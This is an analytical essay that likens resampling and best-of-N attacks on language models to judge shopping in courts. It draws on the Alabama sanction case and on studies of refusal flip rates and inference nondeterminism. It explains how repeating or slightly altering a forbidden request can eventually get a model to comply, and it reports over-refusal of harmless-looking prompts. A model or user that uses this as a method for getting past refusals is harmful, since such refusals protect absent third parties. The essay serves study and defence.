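# Resampling and best-of-N attacks as forum shopping across AI instances

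## Forum shopping in court and rulings by an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can refuse a request in one conversation and grant an identical request in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small, freely downloadable models, twenty times each, and had another language model sort the answers into refusals, partial answers and full ones. When the request was for a copyrighted passage, ten answers were refusals, seven gave some of the material with caveats, and three complied. The request stayed the same on every try while the settings that control randomness varied. A user who was refused could have obtained the passage by sending the request again.

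Resampling an AI model to get a different answer resembles forum shopping in court. A plaintiff who expects to lose in one court can often sue in another, and can sometimes do so even after losing in the first. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on who or what happens to decide, and the person asking has some control over that.

### Choosing a court and choosing a judge

Forum shopping is bringing a case in a particular court because one expects that court to rule favorably. In the United States, a court needs jurisdiction, meaning the power to rule on the matter and over the parties, and must be a proper venue, which usually means that it sits near the parties or the events. Several courts often meet both conditions, and the plaintiff picks among them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024). The defendant can object, or can sometimes move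 the case from a state court to a federal one. The choice of court matters because states have different laws and federal courts in different regions can read the same federal law differently.

Kathy Keeton's libel claim against *Hustler* magazine came too late in Ohio but in time in New Hampshire. Keeton, a former associate publisher of *Penthouse*, sued in Ohio in April 1977 over an issue from May 1976. The Ohio court dismissed the libel claim because the state allowed only one year for bringing it. By September 1980 the time limit had run out in every state except New Hampshire, which allowed six years, and Keeton promptly sued there. The suit went ahead even though neither side lived in New Hampshire and only about one percent of the magazine's copies went there, and in 1986 a jury awarded her two million dollars. Johnson (1988), writing for the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *Keeton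 v. Hustler Magazine, Inc*, then said that the state would apply its own time limit to the entire claim, including the harm done in other states. The two suits were not identical, since the Ohio one concerned a single issue of the magazine and the New Hampshire one concerned five.

Keeton gained from a difference between two written rules. Nothing suggests that the Ohio judge was harsher than the New Hampshire one, and another Ohio judge would presumably have applied the one-year limit in the same way.

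Judge shopping is trying to get or avoid a particular judge within a court system. It changes only who applies the law. Federal courts generally assign new cases to judges at random, which should prevent this, but some districts have divisions with only one or two active judges, so a plaintiff who files there knows more or less who will hear the case. Patent suits are concentrated in Waco and Marshall, Texas, for this reason, according to the law review article *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026).

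A cruder method also works where judges are assigned at random. USLegal's *Judge-Shopping Law and Legal Definition* describes plaintiffs who file several lawsuits making the same claim, hope that one reaches a favorable judge, and drop the others. A variant is to drop a case after seeing who will hear it and then file again. FindLaw recounts an Alabama dispute in which two groups of plaintiffs challenging the same state law, both facing the prospect of having Judge Liles Burke hear their cases, moved to dismiss their suits within nine minutes of each other. Their lawyers told the press that they would refile immediately. Burke said that this "could give the appearance of judge shopping."

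Legal writers disagree about whether judge shopping is a kind of forum shopping. The Congressional Research Service treats it as one, while Nair (2025), in *Get in, Litigants*, treats the two as distinct. The disagreement is partly about terms, but judge shopping also has a worse reputation. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* accepts forum shopping as something every litigant does and criticizes only the choice of an individual judge. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, makes a similar distinction. It compares picking a group of courts that assigns cases to judges at random to striking some jurors from a random pool, and picking the judge to putting one's own jurors on the panel.

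### How a model arrives at a ruling

Companies that build language models write specifications, which are documents describing how they want the models to behave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of what Anthropic intends for Claude's values and behavior.

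The specification affects the model mostly during training, before any user interacts with it. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude produce training material from it by writing conversations in which the constitution might matter, writing answers that follow it, and ranking possible answers. Training on this material adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the preferred kind of answer becomes more probable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise describes the Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation.

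*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), a legal essay that compares models to judges at length, starts from a simplified picture in which a judge identifies the legal issue, turns to the statutes, reads the earlier cases and extends their pattern to the new one, then gives reasons that later judges can use. A model answering a request, by contrast, usually does not look up the passage in its specification that governs the case. This is an inference from how the companies describe training, and it has exceptions. A developer can put policy text into the conversation, where the model processes it along with everything else, and a model that writes out its reasoning before answering may restate a rule it learned in training. Mostly, though, the policy is present only as tendencies the model acquired in training.

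When applied to a model, "ruling" means only the decision to grant, partly grant or refuse a request. It does not imply that anything resembling a hearing took place.

What does take place is a long series of small draws. The model gives a score to every word that could come next (strictly, to every word fragment), turns the scores into probabilities, draws one word, adds it to the text and starts over. Caputo's example is the phrase "Once upon a", which will most likely continue with "time" but could continue with "midnight dreary". Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. If a word has score s and the temperature is T, then

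chance of the word = e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/T) over all possible next words)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer can open only with "Sorry", which has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 0. "Sure" comes up about 12 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 2 percent at 0.5, and about 27 percent at 2. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring word every time. Each later word depends on the words before it, and an answer that starts with an apology will usually go on to refuse, so chance in the first few draws can determine the ruling.

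A higher temperature makes the less likely outcome more common, which does not always favor the user. If the model nearly always grants a request, a higher temperature makes refusals more common. Larsen saw some rulings change even at a temperature of zero, and attributes this partly to tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the grading.

Models can also break rules for reasons other than chance. Both companies acknowledge that training a model on a specification does not guarantee that the model will follow it. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, an older model, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures do not measure consistency. A model that broke a rule every time would score lower, but users would gain nothing by repeating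 a request, because repetition helps only when the ruling varies.

How much a model's answers to the same request vary may depend partly on how its specification is written. OpenAI says it writes explicit policies partly because they reduce variation across similar prompts. Anthropic grants that firm rules make a model more predictable, and uses them for a few high-stakes matters, but otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgment, because rigid rules go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic's approach probably leaves more room for two different answers to the same borderline request, though the two companies' descriptions do not establish whether it does in practice.

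The last ingredient is that each attempt starts fresh. An instance is one run of a model on one conversation, and it has no information about other runs unless someone supplies it. OpenAI says the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. Some chatbots offer memory, but this is a feature of the surrounding product, which adds notes from earlier conversations to the new one. Without such notes, an instance has the same information whether a request is the user's first attempt or fifth.

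Courts usually know about earlier rulings in a dispute. The New Hampshire judges knew that Keeton had lost in Ohio, and *Hustler* argued that this loss barred her from suing again, a question that Johnson left to the federal courts. OpenAI compares its specification to a written constitution, which cannot foresee every case and needs rulings to fill it in. But the comparison is incomplete, because one instance's refusal does not set a precedent for the next and affects later rulings only if the company collects it and trains on it.

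### Resampling, prompt variation and jailbreaks

A harmless example helps to distinguish the ways of asking a question again. While working on an insurance dispute, Judge Newsom of a federal appeals court asked two chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" (Newsom, 2024). ChatGPT answered that it can, while Google's Bard answered that it depends on how broadly the word is defined.

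Resampling means sending a model the identical prompt again to get a fresh answer, as Newsom would have done if he had asked ChatGPT the same question twice. The "regenerate" button in many chatbots does this. The probabilities stay the same, but the randomly drawn answer can differ. In the invented example above, every new try at a temperature of 1 has the same 12 percent chance of opening with "Sure".

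Prompt variation means sending the same request in a changed form. The term can cover a complete rewording, but the attacks that matter most for the comparison with courts make random changes to the surface of the text, such as a misspelling or capital letters in odd places. A reader would hardly notice such a change to the question, but the model receives a different input and scores every possible next word differently, so the 12 percent might become 5 or 30. Prompt variation can therefore change a ruling even at a temperature of zero, where resampling should nearly always return the same one.

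If a prompt changes too much, it becomes a different request. Newsom also asked both chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in general, and later concluded that this was the better question for a judge to ask. Because it was a new question, a different answer would not have shown whether the chatbots were consistent.

Newsom tried actual resampling a few months later, in a case that depended on the meaning of "physically restrained". AEI, a think tank, reports that he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each. The answers differed slightly but shared a "common core", as the National Law Review quotes him. That much variation is harmless when the question is what a phrase means, but it becomes a problem when some answers treat an act as prohibited and others treat it as allowed.

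In the trampoline case, Newsom raised the risk of lawyers and judges "shopping around among the available models or manipulating queries" to get the answer they wanted. This did not alarm him much, since people can shop among dictionaries too. His phrase covers both switching to another company's model and asking the same model again. Switching is close to what Keeton did, because the other model was trained on a different specification and its rules may differ. Asking again is closer to refiling a case in the hope of getting another judge. The specification stays the same, and the user cannot choose a lenient instance, only sample again.

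A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its policy forbids. The word usually suggests a trick, such as a cover story or a disguised instruction, so it doesn't fit resampling well. If a user sends the same plain request three times and only the third succeeds, whether the request counts as a jailbreak depends on when the user stopped.

Defining a best-of-N attack by the whole series of attempts avoids that difficulty. The attacker makes up to N attempts at one forbidden request, by resampling, varying the prompt or both, and keeps the first that succeeds. Researchers tested the method on a large scale in 2024, using random changes to the prompt. The individual attempts may not look like an attack, and in a server log Newsom's thirty queries would be hard to tell apart from a best-of-N attack. But he was interested in all thirty answers, including how far they disagreed,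 whereas an attacker keeps only the one the model should not have given.

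## The argument that repeated requests are forum shopping

A best-of-N attack can succeed only if the model, the product around it and the material the attacker wants all have certain properties. The argument that repeated requests amount to forum shopping relies on the same properties, which can be set out as four premises:

1. Each instance applies the specification afresh, with no record of earlier rulings.
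2. Rulings on the same request vary.
3. The requester can get more rulings cheaply and throw the refusals away.
4. One permissive ruling is enough, because nobody can take back an answer that the requester has already read.

If all four hold, a persistent requester gets the most permissive ruling drawn, and the typical ruling hardly matters. Larsen's twenty answers about the copyrighted passage show the difference. Ten were refusals, seven were partial answers and three were full answers. If these score 0, 1 and 2 respectively, the average is 0.65, which is closer to refusal than to full compliance. Someone who asks once has an even chance of a refusal, while someone who collects all twenty gets three full answers. A developer who publishes only the average is therefore describing the policy as one-time users experience it.

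The reasoning above does not strictly require a comparison with courts. That comparison comes from the word "ruling" and from the idea that an instance relates to its specification roughly as a judge relates to the law.

### Instances as judges

Caputo defends that idea at length. On this view, training data guides a model as precedent guides a judge. Patterns in past cases suggest an answer to the new one and limit which answers are available. The model's answer is "a kind of holding", the part of a decision that later courts treat as its rule. When precedents support several rules equally well, the judge has to choose among them by considering justice or policy. Caputo sees a similar problem in alignment, the work of getting models to act on human values. The most probable continuation of a request for a drug recipe may be the recipe, but the developer wants some other consideration to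 prevail.

This account helps explain why a model's rulings vary. If granting and refusing a request fit the model's training about equally well, random sampling can decide the outcome. A judge in the same position would decide by conviction and would presumably reach the same result a week later, though human judges are surely not perfectly consistent either. Caputo also mentions that some randomness is worth keeping because it allows something like creativity. Removing it would therefore change more than the model's refusals.

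The account fits the first premise less well. Caputo describes precedent as binding lower courts to higher ones and a court to its own earlier decisions. It is distinctive because judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. An instance has no earlier ruling to follow, so it is not in that position.

If the user asks again within the same conversation, the second ruling is not really fresh, because the model still processes the earlier refusal. A "regenerate" button avoids this by removing the refusal before the model tries again.

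A more important qualification is that instances of one model are independent only in the way that rolls of the same loaded die are. One instance's refusal has no effect on the next, but both draw from the same probabilities because they run on the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's constitution lists this among the ways Claude differs from a human professional, because copies of a model that share weights make highly correlated choices and their consistent mistakes compound.

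Instances of a model share the same weights, so their decisions are correlated, which limits what a user can gain by forum shopping among them. If the weights make every instance refuse a request, repeating it won't help, however many times the user tries. It helps only when the weights leave some chance that an instance will comply.

### Noise and leaning

Noise is random variation between rulings by the same model. A leaning is a stable tendency to rule one way. A test that sends each request only once cannot distinguish the two.

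Suppose a developer tests two models on the same hundred forbidden requests. Model A has a 5 percent chance of granting each request. Model B always grants five particular requests and always refuses the other ninety-five. On a single pass, both models will refuse about 95 percent of the time. If a user repeats each request enough times, however, model A will grant almost all of them, while model B will still grant only the same five. The developer can find and fix model B's five failures, but model A's fault is spread over all hundred requests and becomes serious only with repetition.

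In ordinary judge shopping, lawyers try to avoid a judge who they think will rule against them. Resampling is closer to refiling in the hope of catching the same judge in a better mood, which lawyers do not usually do. Whatever leaning the model has is in the weights, which every instance shares, so no instance is more lenient than another. A user who resamples is exploiting random variation in the model's responses.

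The second premise therefore has to be checked for each request. If every instance would refuse a request, the requester cannot find a more permissive one by trying again. But this is hard to confirm, because a request refused twenty times in a row may still have a small chance of success that would show up over a few thousand attempts.

Noise also interferes with another part of Anthropic's constitution. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others, while others could do so little harm that they are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions.

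This reasoning works if everyone who sends the message gets the chosen response, but much less well if the response varies and some people ask more often than others. If 990 honest senders ask once each and ten malicious senders ask a hundred times each, a model that grants the request 5 percent of the time will answer about fifty of the honest senders and almost all of the malicious ones. This inconsistent policy loses nearly all of the benefit of granting the request and prevents almost none of the harm. Refusing every request would have stopped all ten malicious senders, while granting every request would at least have served all 990 honest ones.

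The numbers are invented, and honest people also persist, sometimes with good reason. But the effect has the same direction whatever the exact figures, as long as malicious senders persist more than honest ones on average. Anthropic seems to expect this. The constitution says that many people work hard and iteratively to get Claude to misbehave, and that Claude's good conduct therefore has to be especially robust.

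### What another ruling costs and what one is worth

The third premise is plainly true for an ordinary user who makes a small number of attempts. Pressing a button takes a second, and a refusal has no later consequences for the user unless the company keeps count. Larger numbers of attempts require software to send the requests and a way to sort the answers. Refusals are easy to spot, but it can be much harder to tell whether an answer that looks like compliance is any good.

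That difficulty weakens the fourth premise as well. A ruling is a decision to grant a request, and an instance can grant a request and then answer it badly. A user who asks for a copyrighted passage can often recognize a correct answer. But someone who asks for a long technical procedure usually does so because they could not write it themselves, so they may also be unable to tell a correct version from a faulty one. The most permissive answer may then be useless, or they may have several conflicting answers and no way to choose between them.

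In another respect, the premise understates what the requester gains, because it counts only the best single answer when the requester keeps all of them. Seven of Larsen's answers gave part of the material. If the parts differed, a user could have combined them to get more than any one answer contained, without ever getting full compliance.

The premise also applies mainly to information, because nobody can make a user forget a passage of text. If the user instead wants a model to carry on a deceptive correspondence for a month, agreeing once may produce only the first letter, and the model can still refuse to write each later one.

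### The Alabama case

The dispute over Judge Burke in Alabama is the closest legal parallel. In April 2022 Alabama made it a felony to give puberty blockers, hormones or certain surgery to transgender minors. The law was due to take effect on May 8, so its opponents had a month to persuade a court to block it. *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2023), the report of an official inquiry, reconstructs what two teams of lawyers then did, using sworn testimony from all 39 of them.

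One team filed *Ladinsky v. Ivey* in the federal Northern District of Alabama on April 8, the day the governor signed the law. After one judge stepped aside and some parties declined to have a magistrate judge decide the case, it was randomly assigned to Judge Annemarie Axon. The lawyers considered her a good draw, partly because she had children. The other team filed *Walker v. Marshall* in the neighboring Middle District on April 11 and tried to get Judge Myron Thompson, who had ruled for transgender plaintiffs in a dispute about driver's licenses. They marked their suit as related to that closed case, asked the court to reassign it to Thompson, and telephoned his chambers, but these efforts failed. The chief judge raised the possibility of transferring *Walker* to the Northern District to join *Ladinsky*, and the lawyers consented. On Friday, April 15, a random draw there gave *Walker*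 to Burke.

At 4:41 that afternoon Axon transferred *Ladinsky* to Burke as well. She was four days into a long criminal trial, but the lawyers did not know this, and some suspected that Burke had sought the case. Within half an hour the two teams were on a conference call. They knew fairly little about Burke beyond his opinions from his years on a state appeals court, his earlier political affiliations, and a web page reporting that he had once kept a portrait of Jefferson Davis in his chambers. One participant testified that Melody Eagan, a lawyer at the Birmingham firm Lightfoot, Franklin & White, said on the call that there was a "zero percent chance" of an injunction from him. Eagan did not admit to saying it. Someone suggested asking the court to reconsider the transfer, but Burke would have decided that motion, and the lawyers did not want him to know they objected to him. By 6:33 they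 had dropped both suits.

The *Walker* team did not sue again. The *Ladinsky* lawyers found new plaintiffs and, on April 19, filed *Eknes-Tucker v. Ivey* in the Middle District. Judge Austin Huffaker drew the case and reassigned it to Burke the next day because Burke had presided over a related one.

After three days of hearings, Burke ruled for the plaintiffs and blocked the parts of the law that dealt with puberty blockers and hormones, as he recounts in the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama. The lawyers who had thought their chances before him were "slim to none" got the emergency relief they had wanted from the start. An appeals court lifted the injunction in 2023.

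The investigation had begun in May 2022, when the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts appointed the panel. Every lawyer who testified on the point conceded that opinions about Burke played some part in the dismissals, but they also gave other reasons. The *Ladinsky* team feared losing its position as the lead case, several lawyers did not want to travel to Huntsville over Easter weekend for a Monday conference, and the *Walker* team expected trouble working with so many colleagues. Proctor and colleagues thought these explanations "ring hollow" and noted that the two teams had agreed to combine their cases earlier the same day. Eagan testified that she did not know whether she would have dropped the suit if Axon had sent it to a judge the firm liked. In October 2023 the panel found that eleven lawyers had committed misconduct by judge shopping and referred the matter to Burke.

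Burke sanctioned three of the eleven in February 2025. He publicly reprimanded Eagan and her colleague Jeffrey Doss for trying in bad faith to manipulate the random assignment of cases, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. He reprimanded the third lawyer, Carl Charles of the advocacy group Lambda Legal, and fined him $5,000 because he found that Charles had misled the panel about the call to Thompson's chambers. Burke considered sanctions unnecessary for the other eight. He chose these three after finding that they had refused to accept responsibility or apologize sincerely, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'*. Lambda Legal replied that the findings were mistaken, and the Lightfoot firm stood by its lawyers.

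Eagan and Doss defended themselves mainly by pointing to the rules. Federal Rule 41 lets plaintiffs drop a suit at an early stage without asking the judge, and they maintained in *Respondents' Post-Hearing Brief* (2023) that they believed their decisions complied with the law. Burke answered that the rule does not permit judge shopping. He relied on a 2003 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, called schemes to interfere with the assignment of judges a threat to the orderly administration of justice. Both sides agree that a plaintiff may dismiss a suit and refile it, but they disagree about whether a bad purpose can make doing so misconduct.

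That question is now before the Eleventh Circuit, and Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* lists the filings. Seven law professors argued in August 2025 that federal law does not forbid the practice and that the sanctions could deter lawyers from taking cases without pay. The judges defended the order that December, rejecting the lawyers' claim that they had only wanted to ensure their judge was randomly assigned. Eagan and Doss replied on January 30, 2026, that the judges were trying to rewrite the rules. Their reply is the latest filing Law360 lists, and it lists no decision.

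Charles also faced a criminal charge of making a false statement to the inquiry and pleaded not guilty. A court has since dismissed the indictment in a sealed order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026).

The lawyers plainly misjudged Burke. One ruling is weak evidence of a judge's general leaning, and Burke may well be as conservative as they believed. But the ruling shows that "zero percent" was wrong, and that a team of experienced lawyers could give up a case because of a leaning that did not decide it.

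Someone resampling a model cannot make this mistake, because they don't have to predict anything. The Alabama lawyers dropped their suits before Burke had ruled on anything of substance, so they discarded a judge rather than a ruling. A user who presses "regenerate" discards an answer they have already read. In this respect resampling goes further than the conduct for which Burke sanctioned Eagan and Doss. To match it, the lawyers would have had to wait for the injunction decision, dislike it, and have the court erase it and draw another judge.

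### Court, judge and petition

The refiled Alabama suit went to a different district, got a new random draw, and had new plaintiffs, although the same lawyers were attacking the same law. A person seeking a better answer from an AI system can make similar changes one at a time, and each change exploits a different weakness.

Switching to another company's model is like choosing another court, and this is where a user's beliefs about leniency matter. The user might be as wrong as the Alabama lawyers were, but can easily test the belief in a minute. A correct belief stays useful because a model that leans toward granting one request of a certain kind will probably lean the same way on the next.

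Resampling is like drawing another judge at random, except that every judge is a copy of the same one. The user learns nothing from a success that would help with the next forbidden request, and has to start resampling again.

Varying a prompt is like submitting a reworded petition to the same judge. A rewording that changes nothing of substance should not change a court's ruling, but a change as small as a spelling mistake can shift a model's probabilities. This makes noise harder to distinguish from leaning. At a temperature of zero, a model's response to each exact wording should be nearly fixed, which makes it a leaning, even though nobody intended it and no specification mentions it. To a user who cannot predict which wordings will work, the results still look like chance.

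### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that a conversation with a model has no opposing party. In Alabama, the state's lawyers appeared before the panel, set out the timing of the dismissals and argued that the plaintiffs had delayed their own case by judge shopping. When a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, the people it might harm are absent and do not know about the request, so they cannot point out the user's earlier attempts.

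The court system also recognized the new suit as the old dispute. Huffaker sent it back to Burke in one day, despite the new plaintiffs and the new district. A fresh AI instance cannot recognize a repeated request on its own.

Courts also limit repetition directly through the two-dismissal rule, which generally bars a plaintiff who has voluntarily dropped the same claim twice from bringing it a third time. The law firm Plunkett Cooney's *Two-Dismissal Rule Coverage Update* (2026) describes how the Eleventh Circuit applied the rule in May 2026 to an insurer that had twice dropped its suit over a customer's burned boat. The *Ladinsky* lawyers had dropped only one suit, but they still had to recruit plaintiffs and prepare a new filing within days, and an inquiry followed. An AI user faces no comparable rule by default, and the second attempt takes less effort than the first.

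A model's decision also cannot be appealed, unlike a court's. A higher court undid Burke's ruling blocking the Alabama law, but no one can undo a model's disclosure, so a mistaken disclosure is worse in this respect than a mistaken injunction. When a model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, asking again may be the user's only remedy, but it works equally well for people whose requests deserved refusal.

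A model's decision also isn't binding the way a court's can be. A final judgment can prevent the losing side from bringing the same claim again, and a plaintiff who wins can enforce the result. A user whom a model refuses can make the same request again, and a user who gets help may be refused the next time.

Judge shopping and repeated requests also differ in what makes them wrong, when they are wrong. The decisions that Proctor and colleagues collect condemn judge shopping because it interferes with random assignment and brings the courts into disrepute. That objection applies even if the shopper deserved to win, which is why Burke could grant the Alabama plaintiffs their injunction and later sanction their lawyers. The draw among a model's instances does not need the same protection, because public confidence does not depend on a user accepting the first answer. A person who asks five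 times for a harmless poem has wronged nobody. When a repeated request is wrong, it is almost always because of what the last answer contains.

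## How often a model rules both ways on the same request

The request for a copyrighted passage was unusually unstable. Depending on the model, only 18 to 28 percent of the 876 requests Larsen sent got more than one kind of answer in twenty tries.

Larsen took the requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful prompts, and sent them undisguised. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The last number in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of weights. Each model answered each request at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so changing it changes the draws.

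Larsen measures consistency in two ways. The first is a stability index for each request:

stability index = (answers with the most common label) ÷ 20

The copyrighted passage got ten refusals in twenty answers, so it scores 0.5. A request whose answers all get the same label scores 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. The second measure, the flip rate, is the share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label. It is more sensitive, because nineteen refusals and one partial answer count as a flip. The table gives flip rates in percent, first for all twenty answers and then for the five answers at each temperature.

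| Model | All 20 answers | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |

On average, the flip rate rises from 7.8 percent at a temperature of zero to 19.4 percent at 1, though Qwen 3's rate hardly changes above 0.3. The first column is higher than the others partly because a set of twenty answers is more likely to include a disagreement than a set of five.

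Many flips are between a refusal and a partial answer, which may be of little use to the person asking. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate over all twenty answers falls from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Larsen also found that 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a model and a request produced full compliance at least once in twenty attempts, while the other 87 percent never did. Among the pairings that did, the median expected number of attempts was two.

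Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with an average index of 0.57, compared with 22 percent of the 118 hacking requests. None of the self-harm requests was unstable, and their average index was 0.99, but there were only 15 of them. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance about self-harm, whereas it is uncertain whether reproducing a text counts as harm. Because stability varies so much by topic, a model's average flip rate is a poor guide to any particular request.

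### Flips that come from the grader

The language model that graded the answers is not fully consistent either. For the comparison above, Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as the grader at a temperature of 1. A second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Haiku on 89 percent of the answers that both labelled.

Larsen isolated some of the grader's noise by looking at requests for which a model wrote exactly the same text all five times at a temperature of zero. Any difference in the labels for identical text must come from the grader. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B, and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at that temperature, so the grader caused at least 11 percent of them.

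The true share could be much higher. If the grader was equally inconsistent on the 722 requests where Qwen's wording varied, it would have caused about 42 more flips there, and more than half of the 81 flips would be false. This is a rough extrapolation, because the two groups of requests probably differ. By the same calculation, nearly all of Llama's flips would be real.

Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for these two models using only the answers on which both graders agreed, and it fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Some of that drop probably comes from removing truly borderline answers along with the grading mistakes, so grader noise inflates the flip rate but does not account for all of it.

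### Why rulings vary at a temperature of zero

At a temperature of zero, Llama's wording still changed between runs on about a quarter of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5's on more than four fifths. In principle, the same prompt should produce the same text every time at that setting.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of such sums for every word.

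The order of the additions can change from one attempt to the next because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. A common explanation is instead that a graphics processor divides the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable sequence. The AI company Thinking Machines rejects this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), because the processor adds in the same order whenever it gets exactly the same work.

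To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than any of Larsen's, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 words and word fragments, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all thousand texts were the same. The change also made the model slower. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, built on this method.

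*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that rounding can change the chosen word only if the two best candidates have nearly equal scores. But everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

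When a model answers the same request again, it usually gives the same ruling even if the wording changes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests models on encoded prompts, reports that only 12 to 58 percent of answers matched exactly when the tests were rerun at a temperature of zero, but the ruling changed in 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases.

Batching by itself may have an even smaller effect. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three very small models under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring found a changed label on 0.51 percent of the safety prompts. A human reviewer read 63 suspected changes and accepted only 17 as real, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected cases, and the label changed in 22 of them on ordinary software and in none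 on software that keeps the order of addition fixed.

Larsen's flip rates of 5 to 12 percent at a temperature of zero therefore probably overestimate how often a user could reverse a refusal at that setting, even with five attempts. Kadadekar's correction depends on a single reviewer, but it points the same way as Larsen's own check on the grader.

### Larger and commercial models

Larsen warns that larger models, and those whose weights aren't public, may behave differently. For comparison, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to each of six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while preparing *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a study mainly about a persuasion technique. Each prompt went into a new conversation at the company's default settings, which ordinary users get. Jordan then took the prompts each model had refused, excluded the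 plainly harmful ones, and sent the rest four more times each.

Two models from other companies graded every reply, and Jordan counted only the replies on which they agreed. Across the four repeats, the share of prompts that got both a refusal and some other answer was 1.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 15.0 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three models were between 9 and 11 percent. A first refusal was usually stable, but on five of the six models about one prompt in ten could be refused on one try and not on another.

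Jordan treats these shares as order-of-magnitude estimates and advises against using them to rank the models. The graders disagreed most about borderline answers, and under a looser counting rule every model's share rises to between 21.8 and 34.5 percent. The count also leaves out any prompt that a model refused at first and then answered all four times, although asking again would have helped the user there too.

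Many of the repeated prompts came from collections designed to look harmful without being so. The results are therefore better evidence of how often persistence overcomes excessive caution than of how often it overcomes a justified refusal. They also cover only refusals that the model itself wrote. Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals on the first pass, but a separate screening program blocked another 794 prompts, and Jordan did not repeat those.

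Jordan's main experiment shows how much it matters that each conversation was fresh. It used sixty questions that each asked for a negative verdict on a kind of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the time when the question came first. When the conversation opened with a more extreme version of the question, which Opus 5 usually declined, it answered the original question 65.8 percent of the time. The same sequence reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. An earlier refusal may therefore help or hurt a user who asks again in the same conversation, depending on the model.

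A model's overall refusal pattern can stay steady while its rulings on individual requests change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports highly stable refusal patterns when its researchers re-collected answers from 13 models. But in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, flips to refusal and flips away from it nearly cancelled out. A company that tracks only its model's total refusal rate could miss these flips.

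Small changes to a prompt can also reverse a model's refusal. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, refused more than 94 percent of slightly altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that the models did not refuse. The type of request again made a large difference. The models' decisions flipped more than 20 percent of the time on requests for ransom notes that accompany malware, but never on requests for working malware.

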